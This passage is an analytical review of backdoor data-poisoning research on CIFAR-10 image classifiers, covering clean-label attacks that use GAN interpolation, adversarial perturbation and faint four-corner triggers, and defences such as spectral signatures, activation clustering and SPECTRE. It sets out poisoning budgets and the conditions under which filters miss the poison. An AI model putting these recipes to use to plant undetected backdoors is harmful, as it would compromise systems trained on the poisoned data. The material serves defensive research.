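The method did fail at that amount in a later test. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, used a matching ResNet and a one-pixel trigger on trucks labelled "deer". According to figures in Hayase's thesis, the filter cut attack success from 94.2% to 0.4% with 500 poisoned images, but only from 89.0% to 88.0% with 250. Too much poison is also a problem. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, found that the method's scores ranked a random poisoned CIFAR-10 image above a random clean one 93% of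 the time with 500 poisoned images, but 55% of the time, close to chance, with 5,000. At 5,000, poisoned images made up half of the target class, and at that point squared distance from the mean no longer helps tell them from clean ones.

### A class made of cats and dogs

To test a more varied class, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets" and planted backdoors using cars labelled "pets" and pets labelled "automobile".

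With cars labelled "pets", the filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs, and attack success fell from 89.8–99.7% to 0.3% or less. With pets labelled "cars", it left up to six poisoned images, but attack success still fell below 0.3%.

Only the first half of the experiment tests the worry about varied classes. When the attacker labels pets as "automobile", the filter searches the ordinary car class, and the extra variety is all in the poison. Cats and dogs are also an easy pair to combine, because they are among the most similar classes in CIFAR-10, and training a network to give both the same label does little to separate them in its late layers. (Merging them raised accuracy on clean pictures to about 94%, presumably because confusing the two no longer counted as an error.) Combining frogs and trucks, for example, would have been a harder test, since the direction separating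 the two clean groups might well have had more variance than the one separating the poison.

### What the reviewers asked for

NeurIPS published four reviews of the paper by Tran and colleagues. Two of the reviewers wanted tests on more than one network architecture and on classes with natural subgroups, as well as some account of how an attacker might get around the defence. One of the two also objected to the use of a single dataset.

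The published paper partly addresses this with the pets experiment and the VGG results, though the latter are in the supplement and cover only one further architecture. It still uses only CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels square and whose classes are all the same size, so it doesn't show how the method would perform on larger pictures or on a class too small to give a reliable top direction. A third reviewer, who found it interesting that training strengthens the trigger's signal, asked for a test that varied the number of filters in the network, but the paper doesn't include one.

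The reviewer who raised the point about a single dataset also caught a contradiction. Early in the paper, Tran and colleagues present the cloud and dirt pixels as examples of their attack and write that 250 poisoned images, 5% of a class, are enough for it to succeed. In the experiments section, they write that these two triggers needed 10% because 5% was not enough. Both statements are still in the published version, although Tran and colleagues changed "watermark" to "backdoor" in the second one at the same reviewer's suggestion. Their results show that whether 5% is enough depends on the trigger. With 250 images, attack success ranged from 74.2% to 99.8%, and the two lowest figures, for a trigger on planes and one on cars, are probably those for the cloud and dirt pixels.

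After reading the reply from Tran and colleagues, this reviewer still had doubts about harmless outliers and distinct subgroups, and rated the paper just below the threshold for acceptance. The conference still accepted it as a poster. The reviewer also complained that the authors had not considered how an attacker might evade the filter, and the final paper includes no test of this. In each of its experiments, the attacker put one fixed mark on pictures from one class and gave them a visibly wrong label.

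## How can correctly labelled examples plant a backdoor?

In a mislabelled attack, every poisoned example has a visibly wrong label, so the attacker depends on nobody looking closely. Turner and colleagues asked how likely somebody is to look, and whether the attack could work with correct labels.

The rough inspection test placed about 20 of the 100 poisoned images among the 300 most suspicious. It ranks images by their loss, which measures how badly a classifier's prediction fits an image's label. The most common loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the label. If the classifier gives a picture labelled "bird" a 90% chance of being a bird, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives 1%, the loss is about 4.6.

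The test is a poor filter. It leaves 80 poisoned images in the data, and about 75 are enough for a mislabelled attack in the same paper's experiments. Around 280 of the 300 inspected images are harmless, because a classifier trained on only 1,024 examples gets many ordinary pictures wrong. But an inspector doesn't have to find every poisoned image. A few planes labelled "bird", each with the same black-and-white pattern in the corner, would show that someone had tampered with the data. They would also reveal the trigger, so the inspector could search the remaining images for it.

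Turner and colleagues inspected the 20 poisoned images with the highest loss from each of their own attacks and found no clear mislabelling. Poisoned images may well rank high by loss, since the attacker deliberately makes them hard to classify. The attacker relies on the inspector to look at these images and accept their labels.

### Why correct labels alone are not enough

The simplest way to avoid wrong labels is to add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues tried this, but it barely worked. Even when they added the trigger to 1,250 of the 5,000 images in the target class, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 images.

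Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Narcissus*, that the approach failed on CIFAR-10 until they had poisoned about 70% of the target class. *Deep Learning Backdoors*, a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), describes an earlier attack of this kind that had to poison more than 30% of the class to work at all and more than 40% to work well.

When poisoned examples are correctly labelled, the network can learn to classify them with little reliance on the trigger. A picture of a bird has a beak and feathers, which the network learns to recognise from thousands of other birds. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) describe the same obstacle for text in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*. If a tweet full of hate speech is labelled "no hate speech", only the trigger can explain the label, but a harmless tweet fits that label with or without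 a trigger.

Training makes this worse for the attacker, because images that the network already classifies well have little influence on its weights. With the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to an image's label, the image pushes up the score of that label in proportion to 1 − p. A bird image that the network already recognises with 99% confidence gives a push of 0.01, while one to which it assigns only a 10% chance of being a bird gives a push of 0.9, which is 90 times as strong. If both images contain the trigger, the harder one does far more to connect the trigger with "bird".

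Turner and colleagues therefore set out to make the poisoned images harder to classify, while keeping the changes small enough that a person would still agree with the label. The network would then need another way to fit the label, and it could use the trigger, which appears in all of the poisoned images.

### Two ways to make a picture harder

One method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce realistic images from short lists of numbers. Each list is a point in the model's latent space. Neighbouring points produce similar images, so moving gradually from a point that produces a frog to one that produces a horse gives a series of images that change smoothly from frog to horse.

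The attacker starts with an image x₁ from the target class and an image x₂ from another class, and looks for the points in latent space that come closest to reproducing them:

zᵢ = arg min_z ‖xᵢ − G(z)‖₂.

Here G is the generator, which turns a point z into an image, and the double bars measure the distance between two images as the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values. The attacker then moves a fraction τ of the way from z₁ towards z₂ and generates a new image:

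x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂).

The attacker adds the trigger to x and gives it the label of x₁. At τ = 0 the image is the GAN's approximate reconstruction of the original, and at τ = 1 it is an image of the other class.

Turner and colleagues print the formula the other way round, as G(τz₁ + (1 − τ)z₂), but their figures and a simpler pixel-blending formula in their appendix both put the original image at τ = 0. Their chosen value, τ = 0.2, also makes sense only if the original is at zero, because the printed formula would take the image four fifths of the way to the wrong class. Li and colleagues repeat the printed formula in their survey, but they explain that τ must be large enough to spoil the image's useful features and small enough to preserve its label, which is true only if the original is at zero.

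The other method uses adversarial perturbations, the small changes that make a classifier err. An attacker would normally apply them to inputs for a finished model. Turner and colleagues apply them to training images instead, so that the victim's network has difficulty with those images while it learns. Given an image x with the correct label y, and a classifier with weights θ and loss L, the attacker chooses

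x_adv = arg max L(x′, y, θ), over all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ r.

The attacker searches all images within a distance r of the original for the one that is hardest for the classifier to label correctly. The subscript p specifies how to measure distance. With p = 2 it is the same distance as in the GAN formula, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker has no access to the victim's training, so the classifier in the formula is a separate one that the attacker already has. The method still works because perturbations that mislead one network often mislead others.

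In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues used p = 2 and r = 300, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so if the attacker spreads the change evenly, each number moves by about 5.4 (300/√3,072), or 2% of the range. The bound doesn't cover the trigger, which the attacker adds afterwards and which can be the larger change. On a plain mid-grey picture, a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels would change 27 numbers by about 127 each, a distance of about 660.

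### How many poisoned images the attack needs

Turner and colleagues poisoned 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or all 5,000 of the images in a target class. They began with a fully visible pattern in one corner and trained the networks without random flips or crops. With 75 perturbed images, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the ten classes. Interpolated images worked much better than unaltered ones, but not as well as perturbed ones. For both methods, larger changes to the images made the attack more successful.

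The attacks had no apparent effect on accuracy on clean test images, which was about 92% for networks trained with flips and crops and 87% for those trained without. However, when every image in the target class was poisoned, the network relied on the trigger alone to recognise the class and got all the clean test images from that class wrong. With ten equally sized classes, that would lower overall accuracy by about ten percentage points, which a user would probably notice.

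A sharp black-and-white pattern could make an inspector suspicious, so Turner and colleagues also tried fainter versions. They brightened the pixels where the pattern is white by a fixed amount and darkened those where it is black by the same amount, instead of overwriting them. They tested changes of 16, 32 and 64 on the "dog" class. Poisoning 75 images had been enough with the fully visible pattern, but the fainter triggers needed more, and 300 were enough. With 300 images, each doubling of the change from 16 to 64 raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, and the fully visible pattern raised it only a little further.

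Random flips and crops, known as data augmentation, make a trigger in one corner essentially useless. A flip moves the pattern to the opposite side and reverses it, and a crop can cut part of it off. Turner and colleagues solved this by putting the pattern in all four corners, mirrored so that a flip leaves the arrangement unchanged and at least one copy is always visible after a crop. With four corners, the attack was more successful with augmentation than without it. They conjecture that the extra variety makes the learning task harder and so makes the trigger more useful.

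The complete attack combines perturbed images with a faint trigger in all four corners, and it succeeds against networks trained with augmentation once the attacker has poisoned at least 300 images. The trigger has to be faint in the training data, where someone might inspect it, but it may not have to be when the attacker later uses the backdoor. Whenever the faint trigger worked on more than 20% of test images, a fully visible one worked on essentially all of them.

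Something similar happens with sound. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024) reports attacks on software that interprets spoken commands. For one trigger, the attack succeeded 90.5% of the time when the trigger was as loud as in training and 99.5% when it was louder. When the trigger was at its faintest in training, no loudness at test time brought success above 6%, because a louder or more visible trigger helps only if the network has learned the trigger. These comparisons assume that the paper's lower decibel figures mean a louder trigger, since the results make little sense otherwise.

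### An independent retest

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, repeated the perturbation attack with 500 poisoned images and a visible pattern in one corner. In each of 100 trials, they trained a new network and tested it on one randomly chosen image, counting the attack as successful if the network gave that image the target label. The attack succeeded in 86% of trials. With standard augmentation it succeeded in 1%, which agrees with Turner and colleagues' finding for a trigger in one corner. The retest didn't include the four-corner version, so it isn't evidence against that version.

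The attack's success rate fell to 10% when Schwarzschild and colleagues halved the largest permitted change to a pixel value, from 16 to 8. They describe the limit as applying to the picture with the trigger already on it, so lowering the limit would have made the trigger fainter as well as making the picture easier to classify. Enlarging the trigger pattern from 3 by 3 pixels to 5 by 5 raised the success rate to 97%, while replacing the pattern with a shrunken copy of another attack's trigger reduced the rate to 2%. The network evidently doesn't learn just any small mark, even on pictures that are hard to classify.

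They also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoned share at 1% of the whole set (10% of the target class).

| Poisoned images | Training images in total | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 4% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 4% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30% |
| 400 | 40,000 | 68% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 92% |

These rates would be about equal if only the poisoned share mattered, so the number of poisoned images seems to matter too. But a network trained on fewer images is also a worse classifier and goes through fewer rounds of adjustment, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The claim that the attack needs 6% of a class is based on a class of 5,000 images.

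A real attacker probably could not supply that much of a class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. Depending on the class, the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them. To poison 6% of the pictures collected this way, an attacker would have to control one of the biggest sources for that class.

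### What the attacker has to know

To test an attacker who lacks the victim's architecture and data, Turner and colleagues computed the perturbations on a VGG network, which differs a good deal from the victim's ResNet. They trained it on 50,000 images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Even this weaker attack did clearly better than adding the trigger to unaltered images.

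An attacker without a GAN can instead blend the pixels of a target-class image with those of a random CINIC-10 image. This worked less well than interpolating with a GAN, but better than using unaltered images.

Even the weaker attacker knows what the ten classes are and has plenty of pictures of each. Zeng and colleagues object that many real contributors have much less. If a face-recognition company collects photographs from thousands of users, a malicious user could alter their own without having anyone else's or knowing who else is in the dataset. Both MIT methods need images of other classes to train either the GAN or the classifier used to compute the perturbations. Zeng and colleagues designed an attack that needs only pictures from the target class and some loosely related public images. Later attacks require even less. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report 95.7%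 success on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images and a fixed pattern derived without training a model.

### What the network learns from a hard picture

Interpolation and perturbation both make images harder to classify, but perturbation produces the stronger backdoor, especially when the attacker allows large changes. Turner and colleagues think this is because a perturbed image contains features that point towards a wrong class, and the trigger has to outweigh them. Interpolated images tend to be blurry and contain little that contradicts the label, so a network can fit them by giving the trigger a little influence.

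Suppose a network adds up the evidence for "bird" and outputs "bird" whenever the total is above zero. A blurry bird contributes 0, so a trigger worth 1 is enough to fit its label. A bird perturbed to resemble another class contributes −4, so the trigger has to be worth more than 4, say 5. A clear picture of a plane also contributes −4. If the attacker adds the trigger to that picture, a network trained on blurry birds gets a total of −3 and still outputs "plane", but one trained on perturbed birds gets 1 and outputs "bird".

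To test this explanation, Turner and colleagues added random noise to pictures of dogs before adding the trigger. A little noise made the attack more successful, while a lot of noise made it fail. They expected this, because light noise makes a dog harder to recognise but leaves most of its features in place, while heavy noise destroys those features.

The attack with heavy noise may also have failed because the noise itself predicted the label. If the only very noisy training pictures are all labelled "dog", a network could learn to rely on the noise and largely ignore the trigger. It would then fail to respond when the trigger appeared on a clear picture. Blur could have the same effect on the interpolated images.

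A separate experiment on the perturbed images makes it unlikely that the network memorised individual pictures or learned to recognise the perturbation itself. Turner and colleagues poisoned 300 pictures of cars and tracked the network's loss on them during training, with and without the trigger. The loss with the trigger was about as low as on clean images, and often much lower, but without the trigger it stayed high throughout, even though the network classified ordinary test images well. Removing a small pattern from the corner would have made little difference if the network had been relying on memorised pictures or the perturbation. The network was relying heavily on the trigger, and that reliance may also give the spectral filter something to detect. Turner and colleagues don't report these measurements for noisy or interpolated images, where the alternative explanation is more of a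 concern.

An attacker can also leave the pictures as they are and choose ones that are naturally hard to classify, so that noise or blur can't become a clue. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) reports testing this on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images and the attack by Zeng and colleagues. The attack succeeded 13% of the time with easy pictures, 56% with randomly chosen ones and 90% with hard ones. These figures are good evidence for the central idea of the MIT paper, although Zeng and colleagues shape their trigger to suit the target class, while Turner and colleagues use an arbitrary pattern.

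Choosing hard examples has since become its own line of research. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes work in which Gao and colleagues look for examples with a high loss, or examples that a network learns and then forgets during training. The attack on spoken commands worked best on recordings from the target class that most resembled the class the attacker wanted to disguise. Poisoning 1.5% of the eligible recordings, chosen this way, gave 99.3% success.

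### Do the poisoned images look correctly labelled?

As evidence of label consistency, Turner and colleagues report that all the images they inspected matched their labels. They don't say how many they inspected, and they already knew each image's label and how they had altered it. They did not ask independent raters. The paper includes random samples of the poisoned images, so readers can judge some for themselves.

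The lack of raters matters because larger changes to the images plant a stronger backdoor but make the labels less plausible. Turner and colleagues chose τ = 0.2 and r = 300 by looking at the results. If other people doubted the labels on some of those images, the attacker would have to use smaller changes, and the attack would then succeed less often or need more poisoned images.

Researchers could easily run a direct test by showing people a mixture of clean and poisoned images, asking them to name what they see, and comparing the error rates. They would need the clean images for comparison because some CIFAR-10 pictures, at 32 pixels across, are hard to make out even when unaltered.

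Studies of other attacks have used independent raters, but mostly to test whether people notice tampering. For *WaNet* (2021), which introduced the picture-warping attack, 40 people learned how the attack works and then judged whether traffic-sign images were genuine. They mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, while random guessing would average 50%. For earlier attacks, the highest error rate over all images was 7.7%.

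*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,526 questionnaires from computer-science students on 20 attacks. The MIT attack was not among them, but some of the 20 make similar changes. The students flagged about 90% of images with a visible patch, such as a black-and-white square in the corner, and roughly 50–60% of images with adversarial perturbations. Most of these perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 8, about the same size as in the MIT attack.

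These results don't contradict the claim that the labels look right, because an image can look tampered with and still obviously show a bird. They do count against a stronger claim by Turner and colleagues, that label-consistent attacks "would go undetected even upon human inspection". An inspector looking for tampering would probably notice a sharp pattern in the corner, a point Li and colleagues also make in their survey. A faint trigger is more likely to pass inspection.

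When the students had a few clean images for reference but not the originals, they typically took 66 seconds to inspect 20 images for tampering. At that speed, one person could check the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in about 46 hours. But the students also flagged 12% of the clean images, which at that scale would mean about 6,000 false alarms, compared with 300 poisoned images.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), a more recent paper on correctly labelled attacks, does include a test with human raters. Twenty people who knew what triggers typically look like tried to pick out the one poisoned image in each group of five, and they did no better than chance.

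## When is the signature too faint to see, and can better statistics recover it?

Correct labels can hide poisoned pictures from a person, but the spectral filter might still detect them because it looks for a signal that some examples in a class share. The filter fails when that signal is faint. This may happen because the network relies less on the trigger when a picture is correctly labelled, or because too few pictures are poisoned to affect the main direction in which the class varies.

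### Correctly labelled poison

Hayase and colleagues tested the spectral filter on Turner and colleagues' attack, using the MIT code with the trigger in all four corners and data augmentation switched on. They poisoned up to 500 pictures of deer. When they poisoned 500 or 250 adversarially perturbed pictures, the filter removed every one. When they poisoned 125, it removed at most one, although the attack still worked about 75–85% of the time.

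Correct labels didn't make the poison harder to find in these tests. With 250 poisoned images, the filter caught all the perturbed deer but only 103 of 250 trucks that carried a one-pixel trigger and the label "deer". It caught only 47 of 250 deer pictures interpolated with a GAN. This would be consistent with Turner and colleagues' idea that a network can fit blurry, interpolated pictures while relying only a little on the trigger, though nobody measured that link directly.

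Hayase and colleagues counted the removed images but did not retrain a network on the filtered label-consistent data. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) took that step in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, which is mainly about new attacks designed to evade such filters but includes the label-consistent attack for comparison. They used 150 poisoned images (3% of one class) and averaged the results over three runs. Before filtering, the trigger worked 93.6% of the time. The filter removed 94.4% of the poisoned images, yet the trigger still worked 40.8% of the time on the retrained network.

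These two numbers are hard to reconcile. A removal rate of 94.4% over three runs means that the filter missed 25 of 450 poisoned images, or about eight per run, yet Hayase and colleagues got an attack success rate of only 5% with 31 perturbed images. One bad run can't explain the high average success rate, because complete success in one run would add only 33 points. The trigger itself can't explain it either, since the rate fell to 1.6% when a stronger filter removed all 150 images. Qi and colleagues trained networks both with and without augmentation and reported whichever gave the better result for the defence. One possible explanation is therefore that the removal rate and the success rate came from different networks, but the paper doesn't settle this.

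The percentage of poison removed is a poor guide to whether a backdoor survives. In the same tests, the filter removed only 63.5% of the poison from a mislabelled attack whose faint trigger differs from picture to picture, but the attack succeeded just 1.1% of the time after retraining. When the label-consistent attack used 300 poisoned images instead of 150, the filter removed all of them.

A third test seems to suggest that correct labels make poison easier to find. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), which Mądry co-wrote, argues that a trigger is just another feature of the data. It uses the spectral filter as a baseline for its own detection method. The main results give "poisoned accuracy", the share of triggered pictures that the network still classifies correctly, so a high figure is good for the defender. An appendix gives the attack success rates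 for the same experiments.

| Experiment | Stated poisoned share | Attack success before filtering | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mislabelled | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% |
| 2. Mislabelled | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% |
| 3. Mislabelled | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% |
| 4. Mislabelled | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% |
| 5. Correct labels, perturbed pictures | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% |
| 6. Correct labels, perturbed pictures | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% |
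| 7. Correct labels, unaltered pictures | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% |
| 8. Correct labels, unaltered pictures | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% |

The stated poisoning percentages probably don't all mean the same thing. Khaddaj and colleagues define the attacker's budget as a fraction of the whole training set, but that can't be right for the attacks that use correctly labelled images. In experiment 8, poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 would mean altering every image in the target class. That would have ruined accuracy on that class, yet overall accuracy stayed at about 87%. The percentages for these attacks must be shares of one class, as in Turner and colleagues' main text, so 5% means 250 images.

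For the mislabelled attacks, the poisoning rate is more plausibly a share of the whole training set. Khaddaj and colleagues describe experiment 2 as having a very large number of poisoned examples, and they set their own method to remove 20% of the data there instead of 10%. On this reading, 5% means 2,500 images, or about a third of the images labelled as the target class. They don't state how many images they let the spectral filter remove. If it removed 15% of each class, it would have missed more than half of the poisoned images even with perfect scores. Having so much poison in the class also makes the scores less reliable.

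The amount of poison doesn't explain experiment 1, where even on this reading the poison made up only about 13% of the class. But the two groups of experiments also differed in other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of correct labels. One of the two triggers in the mislabelled attacks had three parts, and each training picture contained only one of them, which weakens the signature. The researchers also trained the networks for the mislabelled attacks with an augmentation that blanks out a random patch of each picture, and trained the others with no augmentation.

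The last four rows are a fairer comparison because all of those attacks used correct labels. The filter almost eliminated the attack's success when the pictures were perturbed, but a third to a half of it remained when they were not. Together with the GAN result, this suggests that the signature is clearest when the poisoned pictures force the network to rely on the trigger.

### A trigger that never appears in the training data

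Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash went further in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* and kept the trigger out of the poisoned pictures altogether. Suppose the attacker wants a network to mistake coffeepots for Scottish deerhounds. The attacker takes a picture t of a deerhound and a picture s̃ of a coffeepot with the trigger pasted on, and searches for a new picture z that solves

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖₂², subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < r,

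where f gives the learned representation. With r = 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, z still looks like a deerhound and carries that label, but its representation moves towards that of a coffeepot with the trigger.

In the main experiments, the victim downloads a pretrained network, freezes every layer except the last, and trains that layer to tell the two classes apart. Training shifts the layer's decision boundary to fit the poisoned deerhound pictures, which puts many coffeepots with the trigger on the wrong side. Over ten random pairs of classes, the networks correctly classified 98.2% of clean pictures but only 43.7% of source-class pictures with the trigger.

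Saha and colleagues then made the spectral filter's task easier by restricting it to the class that contained the poisoned pictures. The class held 800 clean pictures and 100 poisoned ones, and the filter selected 135. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the 135 was poisoned. In the other two, 55 and 8 were. Picking 135 pictures at random would have found 15 poisoned ones on average, so in most pairs the poisoned pictures must have been unusually close to the class average along the top direction.

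The researchers' explanation is that there was little separation between the poisoned pictures and ordinary ones in the target class. This is a little surprising, since the attacker pulls the poison towards another class. Perhaps the limit on pixel changes let the poison move only part of the way. The fixed layers probably matter too. The spectral filter is expected to work because training turns a network's features towards the trigger, but here the victim doesn't train those features and the data doesn't contain the trigger. Both points are interpretation. When the victim retrained the last three layers from scratch, the attack became weaker, but Saha and colleagues didn't report how the filter performed on those networks.

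### When there are too few poisoned examples

The cliff between 250 and 125 poisoned deer has a simpler cause, which the two-dimensional example can show. The clean variance there is 4 along axis A and 1 along axis B, and the trigger's shift of 6 units along B made B the top direction when 10% of the class was poisoned. With 2%, the variance along B is only

1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 6² = 1.71.

A stays the top direction by a wide margin, and the two groups look the same along it. In a class of 1,000 with 20 poisoned examples, the filter would remove 30 examples and catch fewer than one poisoned example on average. The poisoned examples are still six standard deviations from the clean centre along B, where they would be easy to see, but the filter measures along A. In this example, it starts to use B when the poisoned share passes about 9.2%, so a modest change in the amount of poison can make a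 large difference to detection.

A backdoor can be planted with too few poisoned examples for the spectral filter to detect. In Hayase and colleagues' tests with a one-pixel trigger, 125 trucks mislabelled as deer gave an attack success rate of 62.7%. The filter removed only clean deer and none of the trucks, and after retraining the attack succeeded 83.4% of the time. Removing clean examples of the target class may have helped the attacker, but each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the increase could be chance.

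Activation clustering, another detection method from 2018, has the same weakness. It reduces the representations of a class to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters so that each example is as close as possible to the centre of its own cluster. The defender then decides whether one cluster looks suspicious, for instance because it is small. This works when the poison forms the most obvious second cluster. In the example with 2% poison, isolating the poisoned examples would reduce the average squared distance to a cluster centre by about 0.7. Cutting the clean cloud in half along A would reduce it by about 2.5, so the method would separate sitting birds from flying ones instead of isolating the poison.

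Its results can therefore be all or nothing. On the label-consistent attack with 150 images, Qi and colleagues found that it removed an average of 33.3% of the poison over three runs, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give. With 300 images, it removed all the poison.

### Making the clean data equally wide in every direction

A defender who knew how the clean examples varied could easily make B the top direction again by dividing every position along A by 2, the clean standard deviation on that axis, and leaving B alone. This rescaling, called whitening, makes the clean variance 1 in both directions. The variance of the whole class is then 1 along A and still 1.71 along B.

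The defender has only the mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the whole class would divide B by √1.71. The variance of the mixture would then be 1 in every direction, so there would be no top direction to find. The defender needs to estimate the clean covariance from this mixture without knowing which examples are poisoned.

SPECTRE, the method that Hayase and colleagues proposed in 2021, gets this estimate from robust statistics, the same field that supplied the ideas behind the original filter. After training a network on all the data and recording the learned representations, the defender works through one class as follows:

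1. Reduce the representations to their k main directions of variation.
2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean examples with a robust algorithm.
3. Whiten every example, clean or poisoned, by computing h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂), where h is its reduced representation.
4. Give each whitened example an outlier score, called the QUE score (for "quantum entropy").
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, again 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and train a new network on the rest.

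The first step is included because a covariance has many unknowns. The representations in these experiments had 4,096 numbers each, so their covariance has over eight million distinct entries, and a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images to estimate them from.

The second step assumes that the clean data follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in every direction, so the covariance determines how often extreme values should occur. The algorithm computes an ordinary covariance, then searches for a combination of squares and products of the coordinates that varies far more than it would in a Gaussian with that covariance. It discards the examples with the most extreme values of that combination, recomputes the covariance and repeats until it finds no such combination. It works with differences between pairs of examples, so it doesn't need to know the mean first. In the example, the poisoned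 group is centred about 4.5 standard deviations out along B, even when measured by the mixture's inflated standard deviation. The group makes up 2% of the class, but a Gaussian would have fewer than one example in 100,000 that far out. The algorithm can therefore detect the poison even though B isn't the direction of greatest variance.

Once the data is whitened, the defender could score examples by their squared projection onto the top direction, as before, or by their squared distance from the centre in all directions. Hayase and colleagues found cases where each of these failed. The QUE score is a compromise:

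τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) ).

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened class, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance, and I is the identity matrix, which Σ̃ would equal without poison. Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The formula weights each direction according to its excess variance. A direction with no excess gets a weight of 1, and the top direction gets e^α, which is about 55 at α = 4, the value used in all the experiments. With α = 0 the score reduces to squared distance divided by k, and as α grows it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction.

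In the 64-dimensional version of the example, after whitening, the average squared distance from the clean centre is 64 for clean examples and 100 for poisoned ones. The average QUE score is 1 for clean examples and about 18 for poisoned ones, because nearly half of the total weight falls on B.

The top direction alone would do even better in this example, but real poison doesn't always shift in one direction. With 500 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, the whitened poison varied widely along many directions, and the top direction was 36 degrees off the line between the clean and poisoned means. Scoring by the top direction missed 118 of the 500, squared distance missed 3, and the QUE score missed none. With only 62 poisoned images and a three-part trigger, the poison stood out along a single direction, and squared distance missed 22 while the other two scores missed 5 each.

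The defender still has to choose k and find the target class. Hayase and colleagues do both by trial. For each class and each candidate k, they run the procedure, estimate a covariance from the examples that remain, whiten the whole class with it and compute the average QUE score. They keep the class and k with the highest average, expecting the score to be high if the removed examples were outliers. The right k depends on the attack. It had to be at most 55 for one interpolation attack and at least 85 for a very small two-part pixel attack. A fixed k of 100 removed 87% of the poison on average but only 4% in the worst case, while choosing k by trial removed 98% on average and 87% in the worst case.

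### What SPECTRE recovered

Hayase and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10. They gave activation clustering an advantage by specifying which of its two clusters contained more poison.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Poison caught: spectral filter | Poison caught: activation clustering | Poison caught: SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, mislabelled | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
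| One pixel, mislabelled | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel, mislabelled | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Faint stripes, mislabelled | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Faint stripes, mislabelled | 125 | 91.2% | 0 | 16 | 123 |
| Perturbed, correct labels | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Perturbed, correct labels | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| Perturbed, correct labels | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
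| Interpolated, correct labels | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| Interpolated, correct labels | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 20 | 125 |

After SPECTRE and retraining, the mislabelled attacks in the table worked at most 0.4% of the time. SPECTRE missed all the poisoned images when there were only 15, but the attacks no longer worked with so few. The number of poisoned images the original filter needs also depends on the attack. With the stripes, even 500 were too few, presumably because the stripes shifted the representations along a direction in which they otherwise varied little.

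Qi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 support these results. SPECTRE removed all 150 label-consistent images and only 0.2% of the clean training data, while the original filter removed 4.2% of the clean data. SPECTRE discarded less because it removed images from one class instead of all ten.

How much whitening and robust estimation each help depends on the attack. Of 250 one-pixel images, the procedure caught 131 without whitening, 203 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance and 249 with the robust one. Ordinary whitening leaves no top direction, but it still helps because a score that takes distance into account can pick up the poison without one. Against 125 perturbed deer images, ordinary whitening raised the number caught from 1 to all 125, so the robust estimate added nothing.

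The computation is practical at this scale. Running all three defences for all the experiments took about 200 hours of processor-core time, while training the networks took about 100 hours on graphics processors. If the robust step were implemented directly, its running time would grow with the fourth power of the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues reorganised the calculation so that the time for the main operation grows only with the square, but the defender still has to repeat it for every candidate k in every class.

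### How far the theory supports it

The robust algorithm has an accuracy guarantee, but the experiments are well outside the conditions it requires. The clean data must be Gaussian, and the number of examples must grow as d²/ε², where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poisoned share. With 50 dimensions and a poisoned share of 2.5%, d²/ε² is four million, while each class has about 5,000 images. The guarantee omits a constant factor, so four million isn't a strict requirement, but the factor would have to be tiny for 5,000 images to be enough.

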